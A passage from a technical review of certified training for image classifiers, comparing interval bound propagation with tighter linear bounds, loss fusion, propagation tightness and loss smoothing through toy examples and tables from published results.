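| a | 0.5·h1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| b | 2·h2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
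| c | h1 + h2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Both calculations start from the same intervals for h1 and h2, but only the merged margins certify the input, because they are all positive.

Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer and show that it never makes the bound worse. The box formed by the logit intervals contains every set of logits that the hidden intervals can produce, along with others that they cannot, so a minimum taken over the box can only be lower or the same. The merged calculation finds the exact minimum over the hidden intervals, so the last layer adds no looseness.

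To see where the difference comes from, let W_y,i be the weight from hidden unit i to label y, and let r_i be the radius of that unit's interval. Both methods give the margin the same centre, but they subtract different radii from it:

separate radius = Σ_i ( |W_y,i| + |W_j,i| )·r_i

merged radius = Σ_i |W_y,i − W_j,i|·r_i

The gap between the two verified margins is therefore

merged margin − separate margin = Σ_i ( |W_y,i| + |W_j,i| − |W_y,i − W_j,i| )·r_i.

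The bracket is zero if the two weights have opposite signs or if either is zero. If they have the same sign, it is twice the smaller of their absolute values. For label a, the first hidden unit contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the second contributes 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. These add up to the 1.0 in the table. For label b, the first unit contributes 0.8 and the second contributes nothing, because its weights, 1 and −1, have opposite signs.

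Separate intervals are therefore loosest when two labels depend on the same hidden units in the same direction. Suppose a unit responds to fur and raises the logits for both cat and dog. When that unit varies, both logits rise and fall together, so the margin between them may hardly change. The separate calculation still subtracts the full variation of both logits. Some of this looseness remains even if the labels' weights are unrelated. For independent normal weights with mean zero and equal variance, the expected separate radius is √2 (about 1.41) times the merged one. In the toy network, the separate radius for label a is 11 times the merged one.

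Merging takes about as many multiplications per image as bounding the logits, since both use one row of weights for each rival. But the merged rows depend on the true label, so images with different labels need different weight matrices.

### Changing the loss without changing any prediction

The loss from separate intervals also depends on something that has no effect on the network's answers. Suppose we subtract 1.75 from every label's weight on h1 and leave the weights on h2 as they are. Every logit then falls by 1.75·h1. The amount is the same for all four labels at any given input, so every margin and every softmax probability stays the same. The merged margins don't change either, because they use only the differences between weights. But the logit intervals change a lot:

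| Label | Original weights | Original interval | New weights | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y (true) | 2, 1 | [3.9, 5.1] | 0.25, 1 | [0.75, 1.25] |
| a | 1.5, 1 | [3.0, 4.0] | −0.25, 1 | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| b | 2, −1 | [2.9, 4.1] | 0.25, −1 | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| c | 1, 0 | [1.8, 2.2] | −0.75, 0 | [−1.65, −1.35] |

Subtracting the new intervals gives verified margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.1, and the verified cross-entropy falls from 1.255 to 0.848. This verifier certifies the input for the second network but not for the first, even though the two networks give the same probabilities for every possible input.

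Shifting the weights in the opposite direction, by adding 10 to every label's weight on h1, lowers each separate margin by 4 and raises the loss to 4.93. Larger shifts in this direction can raise the loss without limit.

Cross-entropy does not change when the same number is added to every logit, which was one of the two conditions for the upper-bound proof. Adding a fixed constant would also leave the separate margins unchanged, but the amount added here is a multiple of h1, which varies within the perturbation set. Bounding each logit separately counts that variation twice, once for the true label and once for the rival, so the loss changes.

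The merged last layer is a special case of such a shift. If we subtract y's own weights, (2, 1), from every label's weights, y's logit becomes zero for every input, and each rival's logit becomes minus the margin over that rival. The separate intervals then give exactly the merged margins of 0.9, 0.6 and 2.1. But this shift depends on the true label, and a single fixed shift usually can't give the merged margins for every true label. On each hidden unit, it would have to lie between the weights of every pair of labels, which is impossible if the labels have four different weights on that unit.

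Training on separate intervals therefore lets gradient descent lower the loss by reducing the weights the labels share, without improving any prediction.

The two networks in this example are identical only in exact arithmetic. With rounding, their outputs could differ slightly, and a verifier that merges the last layer is analysing a slightly different calculation from the one the network runs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) discusses such mismatches more generally, including how rounding and conversions between file formats can invalidate a proof that assumed exact arithmetic. It implements neural networks and interval bounds in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, so that the proof and the running network refer to the same definition. The margin in this example is 0.5, so rounding is very unlikely to matter.

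### Does merging help in training?

Gowal and colleagues tested the merged last layer on MNIST at radius 0.4. They trained networks of three sizes with two losses, cross-entropy and softplus, and ran each combination ten times. Softplus applies log(1 + exp(−v)) to each rival's verified margin v separately. The table gives the median share of test images without a certificate. The final check always used the merged last layer, so the differences come only from training.

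| Network | Loss | Trained with separate intervals | Trained with merged last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Softplus | 30.09% | 26.21% |
| Small | Cross-entropy | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | Softplus | 20.24% | 19.96% |
| Medium | Cross-entropy | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | Softplus | 18.32% | 18.03% |
| Large | Cross-entropy | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Merging lowered the median in all six cases, but only the 3.88-point improvement for the small network with softplus clearly exceeds the variation between runs. In the other five, the middle halves of the two sets of runs overlap. Gowal and colleagues suggest that larger networks adapt more easily to give tight bounds. The weight shift described above is one way this could happen, since a network trained on separate intervals can reduce the shared weights itself.

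They also say that merging made the results more consistent. That was true of the medium and large networks, but for the small network the middle half of the runs covered a slightly wider range with merging under both losses.

### Dependence between hidden units

Merging the last layer makes the toy network's margins over a and b exact. The margin over c is still too low, at 2.1 instead of 2.3. This margin is h1 + h2, and interval arithmetic adds the lowest values of the two units, 1.8 and 0.3, although no single input produces both. In terms of the inputs,

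h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 0.5) = 2·x1 + 0.5.

The second input cancels out, so the smallest possible margin is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3. The margins over a and b don't have this problem because each depends on only one hidden unit.

This is the same error as before, one layer earlier. The second input affects the margin with a weight of 1 through h1 and −1 through h2. These should cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values to get 2. Multiplying by the radius of 0.1 gives the missing 0.2. We could fix this too by combining the weights of both layers before taking absolute values, but only because neither ReLU's input reaches zero. A ReLU whose input may be on either side of zero isn't linear, so the weights before and after it can't be combined.

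Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, keep track of some of this dependence with error terms. An error term is a number between −1 and 1 that several units can share. For the toy network, we write the inputs as x1 = 1 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 1 + 0.1·e2. The hidden units are then

h1 = 2 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2

h2 = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2.

The sum of h1 and h2 is 2.5 + 0.2·e1, which can't fall below 2.3. Interval arithmetic in effect treats the error terms in h1 and h2 as unrelated, so none of them cancel.

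A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072 error terms, and carrying all of them through a deep network takes too much time and memory. Mirman and colleagues therefore choose where to keep them, using two kinds of layer that don't change the network's outputs. A correlation layer gives selected units their own error terms, which later layers share, and a decorrelation layer turns error terms back into ordinary interval widths.

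They always place a correlation layer for all units just before the last linear layer. In the toy network, h1 would become 2 + 0.2·e1 and h2 would become 0.5 + 0.2·e2, where e1 and e2 are new error terms. The margin over a is then 1 + 0.1·e1, which is at least 0.9, the same as with the merged last layer. This works only if the logits are subtracted before they become ordinary intervals again.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a 12-layer network had a certified accuracy of 17.7% with no other correlation layers. Adding a few well-placed correlation and decorrelation layers raised this to 19.6%, but each pass through the training data took 220 seconds instead of 130. A version with more of these layers took 345 seconds and reached 19.2%, so tracking more dependence didn't always help. All three scores are far below the 32% that Gowal and colleagues had reported with plain intervals on a different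 network.

Another approach works backwards from the last layer to bound the output by linear functions of the inputs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden layers and a large radius of 2. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −56 and 32, and backward linear bounds put it between −42 and 24.3. The true range is −33 to about 18.9, so the interval range is about 70% too wide and the linear one about 28% too wide. The linear bounds are tighter because they let some terms cancel before taking absolute values. They are still not exact because they use straight lines in place of each ReLU that may switch between active and inactive.

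### A different worst input for each rival

Exact margins still don't give the exact worst-case cross-entropy, because the toy network's margins over a and b are smallest at different inputs. We can now put a size on each approximation:

| How the margins are computed | a | b | c | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original input | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.598 |
| At the single worst input, (0.9, 1.1) | 1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.702 |
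| Exact minimum for each rival | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.721 |
| Intervals with merged last layer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.731 |
| Separate logit intervals | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.255 |

The loss computed from separate intervals is 0.554 above the true worst case. Bounding each logit separately accounts for 0.524 of this, ignoring the dependence between hidden units for 0.011, and allowing different inputs for different rivals for 0.019. These proportions would differ in a deep network, where the lost dependence can build up from layer to layer and ReLUs that may switch add more error.

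Using a different worst input for each rival affects only losses that combine several margins, such as cross-entropy. It can't make an input lose its certificate, because certification depends only on the sign of each margin's minimum.

With K labels, the cross-entropy loss computed rival by rival exceeds the true worst-case loss by at most log(K − 1). This is because, if v is the smallest of the exact worst-case margins, the true worst-case loss is at least log(1 + exp(−v)) and the loss computed rival by rival is at most log(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−v)). The limit is 1.1 for the four labels of the toy network, 2.2 for CIFAR-10 and 5.3 for Tiny ImageNet.

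The gap comes close to this limit when each rival is far ahead of the true label at a different input. Suppose a network has ten labels, and each of the nine rivals leads the true label by 5 at its own worst input but trails it by 5 at the other rivals' worst inputs. If no other input gives a higher loss, the true worst-case loss is 5.01, while the loss computed rival by rival is 7.20.

### Bounding the loss directly

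Loss fusion, introduced by Xu and colleagues, uses linear bounds to evaluate all the rivals at the same input. It starts from the sum inside the logarithm of the cross-entropy:

S = 1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j), so that cross-entropy = log S.

The usual method finds a lower bound on each margin and puts these bounds into the formula. Loss fusion instead treats S as the network's only output and finds an upper bound on it directly.

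For the toy network, we begin with the full range of each margin, using the merged last layer. These ranges are 0.9 to 1.1 for a, 0.6 to 1.4 for b and 2.1 to 2.9 for c. Over each range, the curve exp(−m) lies below the straight line joining its two ends. For b, this line goes from 0.549 at a margin of 0.6 to 0.247 at a margin of 1.4. Each margin is a linear function of the inputs here, so adding the three lines to the 1 in the formula gives

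S ≤ 2.393 − 1.108·x1 + 0.571·x2.

The right-hand side is largest at (0.9, 1.1), where it equals 2.024, so the loss is at most log(2.024), or about 0.705. This bound is below the 0.721 from exact margins and close to the true worst case of 0.702. The linear function has its maximum at one input, so the bound uses the same perturbation for all three rivals. The remaining error comes from replacing the exponential curves with straight lines. In a deeper network, the backward pass continues through the hidden layers and adds the error from any ReLUs that may switch.

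Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the usual one if both use the same margin ranges, but they note that this condition generally doesn't hold in practice. Without fusion, the lower bounds on the margins come from linear bounds, while the ranges used in fusion come from looser interval arithmetic. The way logits are compared therefore affects this method too. In the toy network, the separate logit intervals give margin ranges of −0.1 to 2.1, −0.2 to 2.2 and 1.7 to 3.3. With these ranges, the fused bound is 0.953, which is worse than the 0.721 from exact margins.

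A fused bound also doesn't give individual margins, which makes it less useful for certification. By itself, it proves robustness only when it is below ln 2, or about 0.693. The toy network's bound of 0.705 is slightly too high, although all its merged margins are well above zero. Xu and colleagues used fusion only in training and certified the test images with interval bounds.

Fusion's main advantage is that it requires less computation. Without it, the backward calculation carries a separate set of coefficients for every label, so the computation is proportional to the number of labels. With fusion there is only one output, so the computation grows no faster than it does for interval bounds as labels are added. Xu and colleagues measured the memory used and the time for one pass through the training data on four graphics cards with 44 GB in total.

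| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Interval bounds | Linear bounds without fusion | Linear bounds with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 15 s, 4.7 GB | 32 s, 11.3 GB | 133 s, 43.7 GB | 56 s, 18.6 GB |
| ResNeXt, Tiny ImageNet | 93 s, 4.3 GB | 191 s, 7.1 GB | Out of memory | 338 s, 11.7 GB |

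On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, fusion made training 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast on the two networks that could run without it. Two other networks ran out of memory without fusion, even with one image per card. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, none of the four networks could run without it.

The networks trained this way also had higher certified accuracy than those trained on interval bounds alone, by 0.65 to 2.94 percentage points across all eight combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the seven-layer network's certified accuracy rose from 30.44% to 33.38%. On a version of ImageNet with smaller images and 1,000 labels, Xu and colleagues reached 8.73% at radius 1/255, compared with 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues' earlier network.

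These gains show the value of linear bounds more than of fusion, because the networks trained on interval bounds used neither. The closest comparison for fusion is with CROWN-IBP, which used similar bounds without fusion and had a published score of 33.06% on CIFAR-10 with a different network. The difference of 0.32 points is too small to show that fusion improves certified accuracy. Xu and colleagues reduced the weight of the linear bounds to zero as the radius grew. They used only interval bounds for about the last half of training, so any benefit from the tighter linear bounds came from the earlier part.

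### Overlap between hidden units

In a very deep network, the intervals can grow so wide that the numbers overflow before they reach the logits, leaving no margins from which to compute a loss. Mirman and colleagues dealt with this by adding a loss at an intermediate layer. Hidden units have no true label to compare with rivals, so the loss penalises overlap between any of their intervals. If unit i has an interval from l_i to u_i, then

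lower overlap of i = the largest value of ReLU(u_j − l_i) among units j with l_j ≤ l_i

upper overlap of i = the largest value of ReLU(u_i − l_j) among units j with u_j ≥ u_i.

The loss averages these overlaps, counting an overlap as zero when no other unit qualifies. Comparing every pair of n units takes about n² steps, but sorting the intervals first can reduce this to about n·log n.

For the toy network's original logit intervals, the formula gives y a lower overlap of 0.2, because the upper bound on b is 4.1 and the lower bound on y is 3.9. This is b's separate verified margin of −0.2 with the sign reversed. The overlap loss also counts the overlap of 1.1 between a and b, which accounts for most of the total loss of 0.325. That overlap is irrelevant to certification, because it doesn't matter which of two losing labels comes second.

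The hidden layer's intervals are [1.8, 2.2] and [0.3, 0.7]. They don't overlap, so the overlap loss is zero even though the separate logit intervals fail to certify the input. A low overlap loss therefore doesn't guarantee a certificate. It also isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and Mirman and colleagues describe it only as a heuristic.

The paper's written explanation compares each unit with the others, but its printed formula doesn't exclude comparing a unit with itself. If we include that comparison, each overlap is at least as large as the unit's own interval width, and the toy network's hidden layer has a loss of 0.4 instead of zero. This version might prevent overflow better, because it penalises wide intervals even when they don't overlap.

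Both versions depend on the scale of the hidden units. Halving the weights and biases into a ReLU layer and doubling the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged but halves the overlap loss.

The experiments give little evidence that the overlap loss improves certified accuracy. Mirman and colleagues added it to an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network along with correlation and decorrelation layers, gradually raising its weight and then removing it after 90 passes through the data. Natural accuracy rose from 28.5% to 29.5%, but certified accuracy at radius 8/255 fell from 20.5% to 18.5%, and training took more than three times as long. They also used the loss at two points in a larger network, which reached 38.1% natural accuracy but 3.0% certified accuracy after a shortened training run. Two networks with 34 and about 100 layers, trained without the loss, reached certified accuracies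 of 19.5% and 21.9%. Mirman and colleagues suggest that shortcut connections made those networks easier to train by letting them first learn to use a shallower path from input to output. The effect of the overlap loss remains unclear because none of the experiments changed it alone.

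## What training on interval margins rewards

Looseness is the worst-case margin minus the verified margin, so

verified margin = worst-case margin − looseness.

A verified loss depends only on the left-hand side, so training can lower it by making the network more robust, by tightening the bounds, or both. Reducing the looseness by one unit lowers the loss exactly as much as increasing the worst-case margin by one unit. The loss can therefore fall while the network becomes less robust, if the looseness shrinks by more than the worst-case margin does.

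A small network with two labels shows this. Its hidden units and margin depend on a number k:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + k·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − k·x2 + k + 1)

margin = h1 + h2 − (k + 2).

At the input (1, 1) with radius 0.1, neither ReLU reaches zero for any k from 0 to 5, so the terms with k cancel and the margin is 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 0.8. But interval arithmetic gives each hidden unit a radius of 0.1·(1 + k), so the verified margin is 1 − 0.2·(1 + k). The table compares the k = 5 network with the k = 0 network, and with a version of the k = 5 network whose margin is 1 higher at every input.

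| Network | Worst-case margin | Looseness | Verified margin | Verified cross-entropy | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| k = 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| k = 5, margin raised by 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Gradient descent could cut the verified loss from 0.80 to 0.37 by reducing k to zero, without changing the margin at any input in the perturbation set. The last two networks have the same verified loss, although one's worst-case margin is more than twice the other's.

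Reducing k is still useful because it lets a fast verifier certify the input. It also has no drawback in this example, but in a real network, the weights that make intervals tight may be worse at telling images apart.

### Layer-wise and optimal boxes

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied that effect by comparing two boxes. The optimal box is the smallest one that contains every output the network can produce from the perturbation set. IBP computes the layer-wise box by drawing a new box after every layer. They illustrate the difference with a small network whose worst-case margin is 0.3. The optimal box is enough to certify the network, but IBP gives a verified margin of −0.6.

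For a network with two linear layers and no ReLUs, the boxes have the same centre, and their radii are

optimal radius = |W2·W1|·ε

layer-wise radius = |W2|·|W1|·ε,

where ε is a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry. The optimal box multiplies the weights first and takes absolute values afterwards, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. IBP takes the absolute values first. In the example with k = 5, the second input affects the margin by +5 through h1 and by −5 through h2. These add up to 0 in the optimal box and to 10 in the layer-wise one. The first input adds 2 to both, so the radii are 0.2 and 1.2.

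The two boxes coincide for every input only if, for each input unit and output unit, the nonzero products of weights along the paths between them all have the same sign. Networks with no negative weights meet this strict condition, as do some other networks.

The condition greatly restricts what a network can compute. Suppose none of the weights is zero, two pixels both raise the logit for cat, and the first also raises the logit for dog. Then the second pixel must also raise the logit for dog, so it can't be evidence for cat and against dog. With ten inputs and ten outputs, we could freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 weights.

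Most networks don't meet the condition, so Mao and colleagues measure how close they come to it:

propagation tightness = optimal radius / layer-wise radius.

A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a value near 0 means they are far too wide. The example has a tightness of 1/6 with k = 5 and 1 with k = 0. As long as no ReLU switches, the looseness of a margin is (1 − tightness) × the layer-wise radius, which gives 5/6 × 1.2 = 1.0 for k = 5. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number scales both radii by the same factor, so tightness doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

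The optimal box is too hard to compute for a large ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues instead calculate the tightness for an extremely small radius, where each active ReLU is linear and each inactive one contributes nothing. On a small MNIST network, they compared this approximation with the exact tightness at realistic radii. The average error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

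### What tight intervals cost

Networks start training with very loose intervals. When the weights are random, the signed products along d paths partly cancel, so the size of their sum grows only like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. Tightness, the ratio of the first to the second, therefore shrinks like 1/√d as a layer gets wider, and is about 0.056 for a linear network with 500 hidden units. Tightness also shrinks exponentially with depth.

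Training on interval bounds reverses this. Mao and colleagues proved that, for linear networks under some technical conditions, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation never reduces tightness. They also measured the effect on a four-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10. The table gives natural accuracy, certified accuracy and tightness at two radii. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT combines attacks with a tighter bound than IBP, and IBP-R adds interval bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty. SABR, from the earlier comparisons, computes interval bounds on small boxes around attacked inputs.

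| Training | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | – | 0.001 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

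At both radii, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the IBP network's intervals are about 24 times as tight as the IBP-R network's, but its certified accuracy is 10.7 points lower. Training on intervals at this radius therefore largely produced tightness that branch-and-bound verification doesn't require. At 8/255, the two networks with the tightest intervals had the highest certified accuracy. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from their original publications, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps.

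A second experiment, with a smaller network trained at many radii, showed the same pattern. High tightness lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it from 0.01 upwards. The radius 2/255 (about 0.008) falls between those two values.

The same reasoning suggests that networks for interval training should be wide and only moderately deep, because tightness falls much faster with depth than with width. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. In their detailed results, widening a standard seven-layer network raised certified accuracy by 0.09 to 1.16 points in ten of eleven comparisons. The exception is IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they report an improvement in every setting.

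### The paradox of certified training

If loose intervals force a network to give up accuracy, training on tighter bounds should work better. Often it doesn't, and Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, set out to explain why. They compared five ways of bounding a ReLU network:

- IBP
- hBox, which keeps exact linear relations between units but falls back on intervals at any ReLU that may switch
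- CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds
- DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound from 2017
- CROWN, which has the same upper line as DeepZ but chooses between two lower lines for each ReLU.

The tightness score in the next table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius when each bound is used to verify the same ordinarily trained network. This is different from propagation tightness. The last two columns give the certified accuracy of networks trained on each bound and verified with that same bound.

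| Bound | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

IBP has the lowest tightness score but the highest certified accuracy. A tighter bound gave higher certified accuracy than IBP in only one of six combinations of dataset and network, by 0.7 points.

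Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, training on a tighter bound couldn't give a lower certified accuracy. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, any set of weights has at least as high a certified accuracy under the tighter bound, so the best achievable score is at least as high too. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, but training on it gave a lower score. This suggests that gradient descent is the problem, though it doesn't quite prove it. The theorem concerns the weights with the highest certified accuracy, whereas training minimises cross-entropy, and the weights that are best for one needn't be best for the other.

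### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. One example is a network with the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. CROWN's lower line for the ReLU is either zero or the ReLU's input, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. When w is slightly below 0, CROWN uses zero, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly above 0, it uses the input, x + w, and the lower bound drops to just above 0. The bound's slope on either side of the jump does not reflect it. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, and IBP's lower bound is also 1.

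hBox has jumps for a different reason. If a network subtracts two identical ReLUs, the answer is always zero. hBox can prove this when the ReLUs are certain to stay active. If they may switch, it replaces each with a separate interval, and the lower bound can be close to −2.

The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose we move the first layer's weights a distance δ in a fixed direction. With IBP, the output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With DeepZ and CROWN, they are ratios of polynomials, because the slope of each upper line is a fraction that depends on earlier bounds. The degree can multiply at every layer, up to a theoretical maximum of 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent may get stuck.

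Every bound in the table except IBP has at least one of these faults. This is consistent with the explanation, but five bounds are too few to establish it, so Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds. For instance, removing CROWN's choice between lower lines either created new jumps elsewhere or made the bound much looser. None of the repaired versions beat IBP.

Their best evidence comes from deliberately loosening IBP. They widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount, then made other versions that were slightly tighter but had jumps. With a widening of 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, but certified accuracy fell to 57.0% as the number of jumps grew. All the versions with jumps were similarly tight, so the drop is good evidence that frequent jumps reduce certified accuracy. The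 result also shows that a few jumps can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

### The smoothness of the loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured smoothness during training by recording how much the loss varied along each gradient step and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN-IBP gave lower losses than IBP at the start, when the training radius was still small. But their losses varied much more, and the networks trained with them ended with lower certified accuracy than the IBP network.

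Lee and colleagues trace this to the linear functions that tighter methods use to bound the margins. They prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two sets of weights. Two of the limit's three terms depend on how the slopes of those linear functions change. IBP uses constants, whose slope is always zero, so both terms are zero.

They then designed a bound to be both tight and smooth, a version of CROWN-IBP that uses one gradient step to set the slope of each lower line to 0 or 1. Most slopes end up at 0, which makes the loss smoother. Setting all of them to 0 also gave a smooth loss, but the bounds were looser and the results were worse. The table gives certified accuracy for a shallow CIFAR-10 network, with each trained network checked using the same bound it was trained with.

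| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Wong and Kolter's bound | New bound from Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The paradox depends on the radius. At 2/255, both older tight bounds beat IBP by at least five points, but IBP was ahead of both from 6/255 upwards. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large radii, where we would expect IBP to do best. Checking each network with its own bound favours the tighter methods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap at 2/255. In *CTBENCH*'s 2025 comparison, a much stronger verifier raised the IBP-trained network's certified accuracy by only 1.8 points at that radius.

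The two explanations mostly agree. In both, tight bounds make optimization harder for gradient descent, and either a jump or a very complicated curve would show up as a large variation in Lee and colleagues' measurements. The disagreement is over Lee and colleagues' theorem, which Jovanović and colleagues fairly criticize for assuming smoothness that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP don't have. This criticism doesn't affect the measurements.

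The success of the new bound also suggests that how often the loss jumps, and by how much, matters more than whether it jumps at all. The bound outperformed IBP in all 12 settings that Lee and colleagues tried, even though its slopes can switch between 0 and 1 as the weights change, so it can have jumps too.

### Training with tight bounds

If a rough loss is the problem, smoothing it should help training with tight bounds and make little difference to training with IBP. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at each set of weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They proved that the averaged loss has no jumps, but it can't be computed exactly, so they tried two approximations.

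The first, called PGPE, needs no gradients. It compares the loss when a random change is added to the weights with the loss when the same change is subtracted, and repeats this for many random changes to estimate which way to move the weights. The table gives certified accuracy for a small network trained with ordinary gradients and with PGPE. Balauca and colleagues checked every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier, so the comparison doesn't depend on how loose each training bound is.

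| Setting | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings, but part of the reversal comes from IBP doing worse than it did with ordinary training. The initial weights may partly explain that drop. The PGPE runs began from adversarially trained networks, whose intervals are usually extremely loose, while the ordinary runs began from weights chosen to suit IBP. If we take the better result for each bound, CROWN is ahead at the two small radii and IBP at the two large ones.

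The second approximation is a cleaner test because it averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights but otherwise uses the same settings as ordinary training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it raised certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% for CROWN and from 88.76% to 90.71% for CROWN-IBP, but lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% for IBP. We would expect this if roughness was why the tighter bounds had done worse.

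The same method worked on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network trained with CROWN and smoothing reached 59.34% certified accuracy, three points more than the same network trained with MTL-IBP, one of the best methods that combine intervals with attacks. On a smaller five-layer network, CROWN without smoothing reached 53.16%, compared with 45.36% for IBP. Smoothing added only 1.75 points, so at small radii the paradox can disappear without a special optimiser.

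The standard seven-layer network was too large to train with CROWN, even though this kind of smoothing only doubles the computation needed for training. A seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP reaches more than 63% certified accuracy at this radius, with about 14 times as many weights as the network that reached 59.34%. For now, researchers who train with CROWN have to use smaller networks.

That helps explain why interval bounds are still the usual choice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. De Palma also calls IBP the method of choice for training because it optimises well, while branch-and-bound verifiers use tighter bounds after training.

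### Accuracy under attack

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial and certified training. Verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks, so the comparison uses a measure that needs no proof. It counts the images each network still classifies correctly when attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

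On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the adversarially trained network classified 62.2% of images correctly under attack, compared with 57.3% for the best certified method, which used Wong and Kolter's bound, and 47.4% for plain IBP. The best certified method's natural accuracy was also about 17 points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

How much accuracy IBP loses relative to adversarial training depends on the task. On MNIST at radius 0.4, an improved version of IBP classified 89.6% of images correctly under attack, compared with 67.9% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same version was slightly ahead under attack, with 32.5% against 30.2%, but its natural accuracy was about 30 points lower. The adversarial baseline on CIFAR-10 may have been weak, because one of the adversarially trained networks in the 2025 comparison reached 42.48% at that radius. De Palma and colleagues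 also found that plain IBP beat ten-step adversarial training at large radii on CIFAR-10, in experiments with shallower networks and longer training.

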